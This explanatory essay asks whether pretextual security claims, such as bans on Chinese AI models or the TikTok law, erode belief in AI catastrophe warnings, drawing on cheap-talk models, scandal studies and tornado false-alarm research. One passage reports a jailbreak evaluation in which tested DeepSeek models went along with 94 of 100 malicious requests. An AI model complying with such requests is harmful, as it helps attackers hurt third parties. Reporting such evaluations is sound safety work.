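# Pretextual Security Claims and the Credibility of AI Risk Warnings

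## What makes a security claim a pretext, and how the damage could spread

A pretextual security claim is a security reason that a government or company gives for a measure it mainly pursues for another purpose, such as shielding domestic firms or gaining a bargaining chip. Critics have called security claims about app bans, telecom equipment, police access to encrypted messages and the 2003 invasion of Iraq pretextual, and they now make the same accusation about artificial intelligence. Separately, some scientists and company heads warn of catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse or its own actions. If Americans think that a ban on Chinese AI products is mainly meant to protect American firms, do they also stop believing that advanced AI could be catastrophic?

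Such a ban has been a real possibility. Chinese companies release open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and American businesses build on them. The United States had enacted no blanket ban on these models as of July 28, 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Eight days earlier, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) had reported that "ban momentum is picking up again." Officials had also considered narrower measures. One draft order would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

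Techdirt's *The Corrupt, Xenophobic Hysteria Behind The ‘TikTok Ban’ Will Soon Be Mirrored* called the US campaign against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, "lazy, corrupt protectionism" and predicted a larger campaign against Chinese AI.

### The terms

The Techdirt article is an example of perceived pretext, which is an audience's belief that a security reason hides another motive. It would still be one if every official involved had acted out of honest worry about spying. An example of actual pretext would be a ministry that bans foreign security cameras as spying devices a month after domestic camera makers complain about cheap imports, without ever inspecting one of the cameras.

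Protectionism is policy that shields domestic firms from foreign competitors. The camera ban fits this definition, and so would a tariff imposed without any claim about spying. A ban on Chinese models would shield American developers from cheaper rivals even if nobody in government had considered those developers, so a protectionist effect is weak evidence of a protectionist motive.

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules meant to govern them so that the rules serve the firms. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the US airline business. The column argues that, under the airlines' influence, the board approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) for 40 years. Capture can keep out domestic startups, whereas protectionism keeps out foreign firms. People who distrust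 a ban on Chinese models usually suspect protectionism, while those who distrust OpenAI's or Anthropic's requests for safety rules usually suspect capture.

Credibility is how much a source's warning raises an audience's estimate of a danger. Suppose a reader puts the chance of some disaster at 5%. A scientist's warning raises her estimate to 10%, while the same warning from a chief executive raises it to 6%. The scientist has more credibility with her, whether or not the scientist knows more. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that he left OpenAI partly so that people would take his views on policy more seriously. Leaving gave him no new evidence about AI, but it removed an employer whose interests listeners could hold against him.

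Spillover is the spread of doubt from one claim or source to another. If people decide the camera ban was a sham and then ignore the same government's warning about contaminated water, doubt has spilled over.

### Motive and truth

Whether officials are sincere is a separate question from whether they are right. The table shows the four combinations for an imagined government that bans a foreign AI model.

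| | The danger is real | The danger is unreal |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere motive** | Officials ban the model because they fear it helps criminals, and it does. | Officials ban the model because they fear it secretly sends data abroad. Engineers later find that it does not. |
| **Pretextual motive** | Officials want to help domestic sellers and cite the model's weak safeguards. The safeguards really are weak. | Officials want to help domestic sellers and cite a secret data channel that nobody has looked for and that does not exist. |

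Someone who uncovers the officials' motive learns which row the case belongs in. The column is still open.

We should expect many cases in which the motive is pretextual but the danger is real. An official who needs a public justification does better with a true one, because courts, journalists and the banned company will all check it. A product can also easily be both a commercial threat and unsafe. For example, TechRepublic described a jailbreak evaluation, which tests whether users can get a model past its safeguards. Out of every 100 openly malicious requests, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek went along with 94, while the American models in the comparison went along with only 8. The result covers only the DeepSeek versions tested, but it would be just as worrying if the White House banned DeepSeek purely to please its American rivals. Because the weights are public, skeptics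 could also run their own test, which they cannot do with a secret intelligence report.

The motive behind a warning still matters. If a source would issue the same warning whether or not the danger existed, the warning is weak evidence, and listeners should change their beliefs less on hearing it (probability theory makes this exact). But a worthless warning isn't evidence that the danger is absent, so listeners should continue to believe whatever their other evidence supports.

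A real danger does not justify every response to it. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, accepts that there are "legitimate debates" about the security of particular Chinese models but calls a categorical ban imprudent. Opposing a ban on those grounds does not mean denying the danger, and a survey that covers only the ban will not capture this distinction.

Another problem is that officials in the same government want different things. Axios reported that officials who feared regulation would stifle innovation had blocked earlier moves against Chinese models, before some of them left and the national security hawks became more vocal. One official may back a ban out of fear of hackers, while another may want to help a domestic company. The test for "mainly" in the definition of a pretext is therefore whether the government would have gone ahead even if it had stood to gain nothing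 from the other purpose.

Outsiders can rarely tell directly whether a security claim is a pretext, so they look for signs. They ask whether the rule covers domestic products with the same flaw, whether officials gathered evidence before or after they acted, and whether they would drop the measure in return for an unrelated concession. These signs can mislead. Just Security, a law and policy journal, observed that the administration favors open models as long as US companies provide them, and objects to those from companies based in China. A protectionist would make that distinction, but so would an official who sincerely worries about Beijing's hold over Chinese companies.

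### The suspicion in an official speech

At the international AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that those who most aggressively demand regulation are very often those who already have an advantage in the market. He added that "when a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations," political leaders ought to ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent (transcript in Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025).

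Read literally, this is a fair question about motive. Vance did not say in that passage that the dangers were invented. According to lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), he also closed by saying that his emphasis on opportunity did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window." But he had opened by saying that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and he told the audience that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Listeners could have understood him as either accepting safety concerns or dismissing them.

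Brundage agreed that wariness about regulatory capture was sensible and was encouraged that Vance had not rejected safety entirely, but he objected that the warnings do not come only from Big Tech. He treated the companies' interest as a reason to look for sources without one, and pointed to an international report on AI risks that seemed well protected from industry influence. He added that company heads kept raising the alarm under this administration even though they had no strong incentive to do so. The newsletter From the New World quoted the same passage from Vance with approval and treated the companies' interest as the explanation for the warnings. It went much further than Vance, concluding that top AI companies had colluded to push a "Doomsayer" narrative.

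Vance's question also applies to a warning he gave in the same speech. He promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard" and the "partner of choice" for other countries, then warned those countries that buying cheap, subsidized technology from authoritarian regimes would let the regimes into their information infrastructure. A European minister could reasonably ask whether that warning was for the benefit of Europe or of American sellers, though it could be true either way.

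### Three links in the erosion argument

For pretextual claims to erode belief in catastrophic AI risk, people must perceive a pretext, generalize from it to other sources or dangers, and then change their beliefs or policy preferences. Fewer people remain at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the public sees a pretext in a ban on Chinese models, half of those people extend their doubt to AI scientists, and half of that group becomes less worried about AI. Then 15% of the public has become less worried, perhaps only slightly.

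Perception is the easiest link to test. Articles like the one in Techdirt show that some people see a pretext, but not how many. A survey can measure this if it asks respondents why they think the government acted and offers trade and politics as answers alongside security. The link fails if most people accept the security reason or have never heard of the measure. Someone who already dislikes a ban may also start citing hidden motives later as a convenient argument, in which case the suspicion did not cause the opposition. To rule this out, researchers would have to question the same people before and after the measure became news.

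People who doubt one security claim may extend that doubt to similar claims or to very different ones. Techdirt's writer extended it from one US claim about a Chinese product to the next such claim. For that doubt to reach warnings about catastrophic AI risk, people would have to extend it from government officials to scientists and company heads, and from claims about spying to claims about human extinction.

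In the United States of 2026, that jump might even work against the erosion argument. President Trump, whose administration has weighed the bans on Chinese models, posted on September 14 that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX," as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported. A voter who decides that this government invents dangers to help business could just as well decide that it denies them for the same reason, which would make the warnings more believable to her.

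Trump's own posts look like a purer form of generalization. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) reported that the president grouped AI fears with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. David Sacks, his AI adviser, and Sacks's podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop." Here one story about the people giving the warnings covers several unrelated warnings. It is much less clear whether an earlier discredited claim caused any of this, since Trump had opposed AI regulation all along and the hoax label may simply follow from that. Who generalizes still matters, because a president can change policy without any movement in the polls.

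An experiment could isolate the effect of a pretextual ban on trust. A random half of the participants would read about a ban with an obvious commercial motive, and then everyone would rate their trust in the government, AI scientists and an unrelated group such as doctors. If only trust in the government fell, that would count against the idea that distrust spreads, while a fall in trust in AI scientists too would support it. If trust in doctors also fell, the story would have made people more cynical in general.

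The last link, a change in belief or policy preference, needs two separate measurements because either can change without the other. On the day of Trump's hoax posts, Vance told reporters that there are "obviously risks to AI," but that frontier companies begging for regulation felt like "a Trojan horse," according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). From the other side of politics, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither man denies the risk, but their distrust of the companies affects which rules they would accept and from whom.

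Trump reasoned differently. ABC News reported that he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." This is hard to reconcile with the Trojan horse accusation, because firms do not capture a regulator in order to go bankrupt. If the rules would ruin the companies requesting them, that would be a reason to think the companies meant what they said.

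This last link would be supported if people who came to suspect a hidden motive afterwards reported lastingly less worry about AI, or less support for rules, than similar people who had not. High suspicion alongside steady or rising worry would be only partial evidence against it, since worry might have risen further without the suspicion. Events also change what people believe. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described officials who had "all but sneered" at AI safety and were reconsidering because of a new frontier model. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported the same turn in May, in an administration that had spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's safety efforts. By September the president was calling the danger a hoax. Vance had voiced the same suspicion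 of the companies before the first of these turns and after the second, so this suspicion alone cannot explain why the administration's concern rose and then fell.

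## How suspected motives change belief in a warning

Economists have studied how far a listener should believe a speaker who knows more but may want something different. They call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. For most of the public, a government's warning about a foreign product is close to cheap talk.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows the facts and a receiver who then acts in a way that affects both. They found that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's can still convey something true, but only roughly, in effect by reporting a range that contains the truth.

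Suppose an adviser knows how serious a danger is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. A minister wants her response to match the danger, while the adviser always wants a response 10 points stronger. If the minister took his numbers at face value, he would report 60 when the true level was 50. She would expect this and subtract 10, he would then add 20, and soon she could learn nothing from his numbers.

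The adviser can still report truthfully if he uses two vaguer messages, "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above. The minister answers with the midpoint of each range, 15 or 65. When the danger is 25, the adviser wants a response of 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he truthfully says "low." When it is exactly 30, he wants 40, which is midway between the two responses, so he doesn't care which message he sends.

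The adviser's "low" covers 30 points of the scale and his "high" covers 70, so his reassurances are more precise than his alarms. If he wanted a response 25 points too strong, the "low" range would shrink to nothing and the minister would learn nothing from him.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that a speaker can reveal everything he knows if he and the listener want the same thing, but his talk conveys no information if one person's gain is always the other's loss. Most disputed security claims fall somewhere between these extremes, since a government that wants to help domestic sellers usually also wants to keep its citizens from being hacked.

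*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to claims that a speaker can withhold but cannot falsify. A secret intelligence assessment is close to cheap talk, while a published test of a model that anyone can download is much closer to the other end.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines how credibility changes over time. The listener is unsure of the speaker's motives and can judge them only by what the speaker does, so speakers become credible by being repeatedly accurate. An enemy therefore has a reason to act like a friend for a while and then exploit the listener's trust with a lie. So a long record of accurate small warnings is weaker support for a warning of catastrophe than it seems, because an enemy would gain most by lying when the stakes are high.

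### How much a warning should change belief

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how suspicion about a speaker's motives should affect belief in a warning. If a danger exists in 200 of 1,000 situations where it might, a listener should put the chance of danger at 20% before hearing a warning.

Suppose a danger is real in 200 of 1,000 cases, so a listener starts out believing there is a 20% chance of danger. An honest source warns her in 90% of the cases where the danger is real and 10% of the cases where it is not. That produces 180 correct warnings and 80 mistaken ones, so after a warning the chance of danger is 180 out of 260, or 69%. An opportunist who gains from alarm warns her in all 1,000 cases and is right in 200 of them, so after his warning the chance of danger is still 20%.

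Now suppose she thinks the source is equally likely to be honest or an opportunist. In half of the situations, the source is honest and gives 130 warnings, 90 of them correct. In the other half, the source is an opportunist and gives 500 warnings, 100 of them correct. In total, 190 of the 630 warnings are correct, so her belief that a warning is correct rises only to 30%.

| Chance that the source is an opportunist | Belief after a free warning | Belief after a costly warning |
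|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 69% |
| 10% | 54% | 64% |
| 50% | 30% | 43% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

(The last column assumes that a cost cuts the opportunist's warnings to 30% of situations and leaves the honest source's unchanged.)

Even a 10% chance that a source is an opportunist lowers belief in its warning from 69% to 54%, because opportunists warn so much more often than honest sources that they account for a large share of the warnings people hear.

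In the bottom row, which matters most for pretextual claims, a known opportunist's warning leaves belief unchanged at 20%. A warning would lower belief only if the source were more likely to give it when there is no danger. A burglar who reports fires only in buildings that are not burning would be such a source, but a ministry that wants to protect domestic firms has no reason to avoid warning about real dangers.

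Exposing a pretext can still be a good reason to believe a warning less. Someone who trusted the source completely was 69% confident in the warning and should return to 20%. The more a person's belief rested on that source, the further it should fall.

The opportunist always gives a warning, so if the source says nothing, the listener knows the source is honest and should put the chance of danger at about 3%.

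### When the warning costs something

A costly signal is an action that a sincere source is more willing to take than an insincere one. Suppose a source must give up something valuable to warn, and this deters the opportunist 70% of the time, so he warns in 30% of situations, still regardless of the facts. If the honest source warns as often as before, a listener who thinks the source is equally likely to be honest or opportunistic hears 120 correct warnings out of 280, and her belief rises to 43% instead of 30%.

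A sacrifice makes it more likely that the person warning is honest, though it doesn't make an opportunist any better informed. The listener should put the chance that a warning came from the honest source at 21% if it required no sacrifice and at 46% if it did. If an opportunist would never make the sacrifice, a warning restores her belief in it to the full 69%, however suspicious she was at first. An AI company can therefore make its warnings more credible by delaying its own product, provided the delay really hurts it.

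Walster, Aronson and colleagues found something similar in a 1966 experiment, recounted in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*. A criminal who called for stronger law enforcement was persuasive, and listeners could see that this position went against the criminal's own interest. The result suggests that people consider whether a message serves the speaker's interest as well as the speaker's general character. But the experiment concerned persuasion about policy, and a criminal's interest in weak policing is much easier to see than a company's interest in regulation.

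Speakers can also pretend to have no stake in what they say. A textbook from Macmillan describes advertisers who pay writers to pose as delighted customers and add deliberate typos to their reviews. Typos are easy to add, so readers who know the trick should not treat them as a sign of sincerity. A company's expression of regret about its own technology is similarly weak evidence of sincerity if it leads to no action.

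The personal risk of giving a warning can also keep honest people silent. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including AI researchers and local policymakers. The studies found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they fear blame if nothing happens. People were more reluctant when they would be the only one warning and when the risk was speculative. The paper suggests that anonymous warning systems could help, though anonymity would also remove the personal risk that makes a named warning convincing.

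Suppose the deterrent also halves how often the honest source warns. If listeners think the source is equally likely to be honest or opportunistic, their belief after a warning would be 35%, barely above the 30% when nothing deters either source. A deterrent helps listeners only to the extent that it discourages opportunists more than honest people. Fear of looking foolish may discourage honest people more, because opportunists' gains from the alarm help make up for the embarrassment.

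### When doubt should pass to a second source

Suppose the ministry from the earlier example, which banned foreign security cameras to help domestic makers, turns out to have invented the spying claim. A newspaper had also warned about the cameras. Whether people should now doubt the newspaper depends on what it shares with the ministry.

The newspaper might have relied on the ministry's information. If it only repeated the ministry's report, its warning added no evidence, and the listener should go back to 20%. If the newspaper's own engineers took the cameras apart, and they are as reliable as the honest source above, she should stay at 69%. Before the scandal, two independent honest warnings would have justified a belief of 95%, while one warning and a copy of it justified only 69%.

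The newspaper might also share a motive with the first source. If its owner makes cameras too, the listener may put the chance that the paper is an opportunist at one half, and its warning then raises her belief only to 30%. Sources can share information without sharing a motive, as when a university scientist with no stake in an AI company's profits relies on its unpublished tests. They can also share a motive but have separate information, as when an employee who benefits from the company's profits runs her own tests.

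People rarely reason this carefully and are more likely to group sources into categories. *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians* (Bless and Schwarz, 1991) showed how much the category matters. Bless and Schwarz gave questionnaires to 32 students at the University of Mannheim who had reported no party preference. Half were first asked to name politicians involved in the Barschel affair, a West German political scandal, while the others got that question last. All the students rated the trustworthiness of politicians in general and of three well-known politicians who had played no part in the affair, on a scale from 1 to 11.

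Among students who rated politicians in general first, thinking about the scandal lowered the average rating from 5.0 to 3.4. Among those who rated the three individuals first, it raised the average from 4.9 to 5.6. Bless and Schwarz argue that the culprits lower the rating of politicians in general because they belong to that category. When people rate another individual, they argue, the culprits serve as a comparison instead, which makes an innocent politician look better.

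The experiment had only eight students in each group. The fall in general trust was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the rise for individuals was not. The evidence for a difference between the two was stronger (p < 0.008). The students gave their ratings within minutes of recalling the scandal, so the experiment can't show how long any loss of trust lasts. Bless, Igou and colleagues found the same pattern in *Reducing context effects by adding context information*, and both effects shrank when other relevant politicians came to mind.

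Question order could reverse the result for politicians in general. Students who thought about the scandal and rated the three individuals first then gave politicians in general 5.5, compared with 4.1 among those without the reminder. They seem to have based their second answer on their first. A pollster asking whether a security pretext had damaged trust in "experts" could find harm or benefit depending on whether the questionnaire named particular experts first.

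Individuals don't always gain. Bless and Schwarz expected unknown politicians to suffer along with the group, because people could judge them only by the group. They also thought people might see someone who visibly resembled the culprits as another crook. Their data didn't support the second idea. One of the three politicians had been in at least two earlier scandals, but the reminder affected his ratings no differently. If the first idea is right, a famous AI scientist might look better beside a distrusted chief executive, while an unfamiliar scientist would look worse.

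Evidence from a real scandal suggests wider damage among some people. In *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate*, von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes (2020) surveyed voters before and just after a major scandal broke late in an election campaign, so they could observe changes that a single poll cannot show. The candidate's standing fell most among his own supporters. Those who knew most about the scandal also came to trust other politicians less, even when their opinion of the candidate had not worsened.

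*Political Scandals and Vertical Contagion*, which studies whether a scandal at one level of government hurts another, draws on the same theory, that doubt spreads when people think the bad news applies to the wider category. It also notes that there is little evidence on the question. How far doubt about AI warnings spreads would then depend largely on whether people think "the government," "the AI industry" or "everyone who warns about AI" misled them.

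### False alarms

Sources also lose credibility when the danger they warn of fails to appear. In the worked example, suppose a listener thinks a source is equally likely to be honest or opportunistic. She hears a warning that required no sacrifice from the source, then learns that there was no danger. Opportunists give ten times as many false alarms as honest sources, so her belief that the source is honest should fall from 50% to 9%. The source's next warning about a new danger would raise her belief in that danger only from 20% to 21%. A correct warning wouldn't restore her trust, since an opportunist would have given it too.

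US tornado warnings are a good place to look for this effect because about three quarters are false alarms, meaning no tornado follows, and the proportion varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different proportions of false alarms. Where the proportion was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

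Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, found a relationship in the same direction using data from 1998 to 2017, after accounting for the tornado's energy, the population in its path and the share of people in mobile homes. Their estimate implies about 6% more casualties for each 10-point rise in the false-alarm ratio. Warnings cut casualties by 55%, so people in these areas were not ignoring them altogether.

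Neither analysis observed people deciding whether to take shelter. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) came closer, using 804 telephone interviews, each conducted within about a month of one of 17 weather events. The odds that people took protective action fell by about 2% for each extra percentage point in their county's false-alarm ratio. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and the researchers urged significant caution about the result.

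Their respondents had little idea how common false alarms were. On a scale from 1 to 10, 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2, although most areas had false alarm ratios above 50%. How common a respondent thought false alarms were did not predict what she did. This doesn't fit easily with the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the villagers stop coming because they have noticed the lies. Perhaps people learn from experience without being able to report what they learned, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some other way that affects sheltering.

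*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action, but people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44% said it would make them more critical. Relief and gratitude rose sharply when a warning proved false, while anger did not change.

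These results don't rule out a modest effect. The average false-alarm ratio in respondents' counties was about 88%, and around 30% of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been false. With so many people near the top of the scale, a survey could easily miss a difference. People may also describe themselves as more patient than they are. Still, much of the earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that Trainor and colleagues reviewed found no false-alarm effect either.

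*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) uses an experiment, which avoids the problem of comparing different places. Members of the British public played a game of ten seasons for money. In each season, they saw a forecast and said how many of their 500 points they would pay for protection against extreme weather. Some players were randomly given a forecast system that produced false alarms in nearly half of the first nine seasons, compared with about one in seven for an accurate system. Players with the unreliable system offered to pay less for protection after a warning, so false alarms did weaken their response. But the effect was small compared with that of the probability in the forecast, which players continued to follow.

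The weather evidence therefore supports a limited cry-wolf effect. People also seem to judge a false alarm partly by its context. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards. Most still wanted to follow the alerts, but they were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts, after a year of almost daily missile alerts.

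### Rare and unprecedented dangers

These studies mostly concern honest error. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings* (2026) describes a storm in which a buoy measured a wave of around 10 metres, but the damage on shore depended on tides and local terrain that models capture imperfectly. Forecasters who warn in such conditions will sometimes be wrong, but people don't suspect them of warning for profit. Suspecting a pretext means suspecting bad faith, and that could damage credibility more than a missed forecast would.

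Some people see bad faith even in weather warnings. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, but 35% described an unjustified one, and a few of those spoke of lies. Openness about mistakes can reduce scepticism, according to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023). That advice suits an agency explaining an honest error, but an official with a hidden motive would have to admit the motive to follow it.

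The scandal studies are a closer match on motive, but their outcome is less relevant because they measure trust in politicians rather than belief in a danger. A voter who thinks every politician is corrupt can still believe that floods are a danger because she has seen them.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so people can't learn from warnings about one the way they learn from tornado warnings, which prove right or wrong within hours. Suppose a scientist warns of a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, and either she is honest and the figure is correct, or she made it up and there is no danger. If the decade passes without a catastrophe, a listener who thought these equally likely should lower their confidence that she is honest only from 50% to 47%, because a quiet decade was likely either way. People may still treat the warning as a false alarm.

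There is some sign that false alarms can weaken people's response to a danger they have never experienced. In Carnation, Washington, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that she would still feel panic but would wait to find out whether the alarm was real. Another drove to the evacuation site every time. These two accounts are anecdotal, but the first suggests that people can still fear a danger after they lose trust in the alarm.

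Lower belief also doesn't always mean less precaution. If a safety measure costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. A listener whose estimate of that chance drops from 69% to 20% should still want it. Taking precautions against a tornado usually means spending a few minutes in a basement, but people disagree about the cost of AI precautions as well as the size of the danger, so neither body of research can replace experiments on AI warnings.

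The 20% starting point is the hardest part of the worked example to apply to AI risk. People can base their starting estimate for a familiar hazard on weather records and their own memories, but most have to rely on experts for an unprecedented one. If they came to distrust all of those experts at once, they would be left with little better than a guess.

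## The TikTok ban and the fall in public support

The American campaign against TikTok ran from 2020 to 2026, under two presidents. Officials justified it on security grounds. They said China's government could order ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to hand over the data the app had collected about Americans, and could secretly manipulate which videos the app recommended. Pollsters asked the public about a ban for most of that time, so their results can help show whether belief in the danger fell as reasons to doubt the officials increased.

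### From the 2020 orders to the 2024 law

In August 2020, President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, and days later he ordered the company to sell TikTok's US business. He justified the ban by writing that Chinese apps threatened the country's "national security, foreign policy, and economy," according to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Federal courts blocked the ban before it took effect, because Trump had exceeded his powers under the emergency law he relied on.

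Trump had already given people a reason to doubt him. When an interviewer asked him about TikTok that July, he complained about the coronavirus and called what China had done to the world "disgraceful." Jang and MehChu, in *Old Scripts, New Platforms*, treat this answer as revealing his true motive. American companies also stood to gain. Lambert (2020), in *Half of Americans oppose Trump’s potential ban of TikTok*, reported that Microsoft and Oracle planned to bid for the app, and a seller facing a deadline usually gets a worse price. Still, Trump could have both wanted to punish China and believed the app was a spying risk.

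The Biden administration spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating over safeguards that would have let ByteDance keep TikTok. The company promoted Project Texas, a $1.5 billion plan to put American users' data under the control of a US-based entity. Officials decided that ByteDance's proposals did not reduce the risk enough, and lawmakers dismissed Project Texas as a "marketing scheme." Jang and MehChu see this as a presumption of guilt that no safeguard could overcome. But the long talks count against the idea that the administration mainly wanted an American owner for TikTok, since it could have insisted on a sale from the start. Officials also had a technical objection to ByteDance's use of American users' data to train TikTok's recommendation algorithm in China. According to the government, the company had declined to agree to stop.

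Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. Biden signed it in April 2024. The law required US app stores and hosting companies to stop serving TikTok on January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. It also let the president designate other social media apps controlled by foreign adversaries. That power might extend to the Chinese AI app DeepSeek, according to the Quincy Institute's *The Lessons of Tik Tok*.

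Supporters of the law spoke as if China were already spying through the app. Representative Ashley Hinson called it the Communist Party's "spyware." The public evidence was weaker. A House committee's 18-page report on the legislation showed that TikTok collected a great deal of data and that Chinese authorities had power over ByteDance, but the Quincy Institute found no proven case in the report of anyone using TikTok to harm Americans. Robert Joyce, the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, said people always look for a smoking gun in such technologies, but he thought of TikTok as a "loaded gun." Meanwhile, Free Malaysia Today's *TikTok’s possible ban is losing American support, survey finds* (2024) reported that Biden had opened a TikTok account.

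Some lawmakers also objected to what people were posting. In May 2024, Senator Mitt Romney linked Congress's support for the law to the number of TikTok posts that mentioned Palestinians. Critics could take this as an admission that Congress wanted to suppress an opinion. But Romney may have thought that Beijing was promoting those posts, which would make his remark a version of the manipulation argument. That argument is always open to the suspicion of censorship, because officials who fear foreign propaganda will complain about the same videos as officials who dislike the point of view.

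Other critics suspected protectionism. Opinio Juris' *The US-China Mirror* (2025) argued that American officials rarely backed such security claims with clear evidence and often seemed to be trying to "protect national industries." Jang and MehChu, who think the main cause was an old prejudice against Asians, add that American companies faced few consequences for cooperating with Beijing. Apple kept Chinese users' data on state-controlled servers, and Zoom blocked activists' accounts at Beijing's request, but nobody in Washington tried to shut either company down. Neither example matches the danger officials described, which was to Americans' data. Facebook's data-sharing deals with Chinese device makers, which Jang and MehChu also mention, are a closer comparison.

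### What the Supreme Court accepted

TikTok and a group of its users sued, arguing that the law violated their right to free speech. On January 17, 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, relying only on the data argument.

The government's strongest argument concerned data collection. TikTok collected extensive data on its 170 million American users, including information about their devices and typing rhythms. If a user shared a contact list, the app could also take the names, photos and job titles of people who had never signed up. Chinese law required ByteDance to help with intelligence work, and China had spent years building datasets on Americans. Officials feared that Beijing would use TikTok's data to track federal employees or find material for blackmail.

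Weaker remedies might not have worked. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote separately, observed that warning users about the risk would not protect the people in their contact lists. Fines and prison terms for TikTok's American staff would not deter Chinese agents, and the software was so large and complex that investigators might never detect a violation.

TikTok's lawyers did not seriously dispute how much data the app collected. They argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had more efficient ways of getting it. The justices answered that Congress could act on a reasonable prediction even if China had not yet used TikTok to get the data. The ruling therefore supports the claim that the danger was plausible, but it does not establish how likely it was.

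Lawyers challenging the TikTok ban pointed out that the law spared other apps that could collect just as much data, which they said suggested that Congress had another motive. The Supreme Court replied that a legislature may address a problem one part at a time, and that TikTok's scale and its exposure to Chinese control justified singling it out.

The manipulation argument was more troublesome than the data argument. A lower court had accepted both, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland* explains. TikTok's lawyers said that the manipulation argument was an attack on speech and that Congress would not have passed the law without it. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to rely on it, and Justice Gorsuch approved, writing, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'"

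Instead, the justices considered whether Congress would have passed the law for the sake of data alone, which is a good test for pretext. They concluded it would have, partly because the House committee's report dealt overwhelmingly with data. This is real evidence of Congress's motive, but it has limits, since lawmakers who expect a lawsuit have every reason to put their most defensible argument in the official report. The justices also said they were especially wary of "parsing Congress's motives," and they ruled a week after hearing the case.

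The government had also filed classified evidence, which it withheld from TikTok's lawyers. The justices decided the case without it. Outsiders can therefore check the reasoning against the public record, but they can't tell whether the secret files contain strong proof of spying or none. Officials may have good reason to keep such proof secret, since publishing it could reveal how they got it. Gorsuch suggested that Congress or the committee that writes court rules might look for a way to let the other side challenge classified evidence.

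### A year without enforcement

TikTok went offline in the United States that weekend and returned almost at once (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025). Trump took office on January 20 and told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed the president a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if he certified progress toward a sale. Trump repeatedly renewed the delay, and ByteDance kept TikTok for about a year after the deadline.

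Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, now said he had "a warm spot in my heart for TikTok." He said it was popular with children and parents and that saving it would be good for the economy. This looks odd if he believed a foreign adversary was using the app to spy on half the country. But his decision to postpone the ban is better evidence of his own beliefs than of Congress's, since Congress had passed the law under his predecessor. And he may have taken the danger seriously but decided that a shutdown would do him too much political harm. The Quincy Institute reported that observers considered the postponement very good for him politically.

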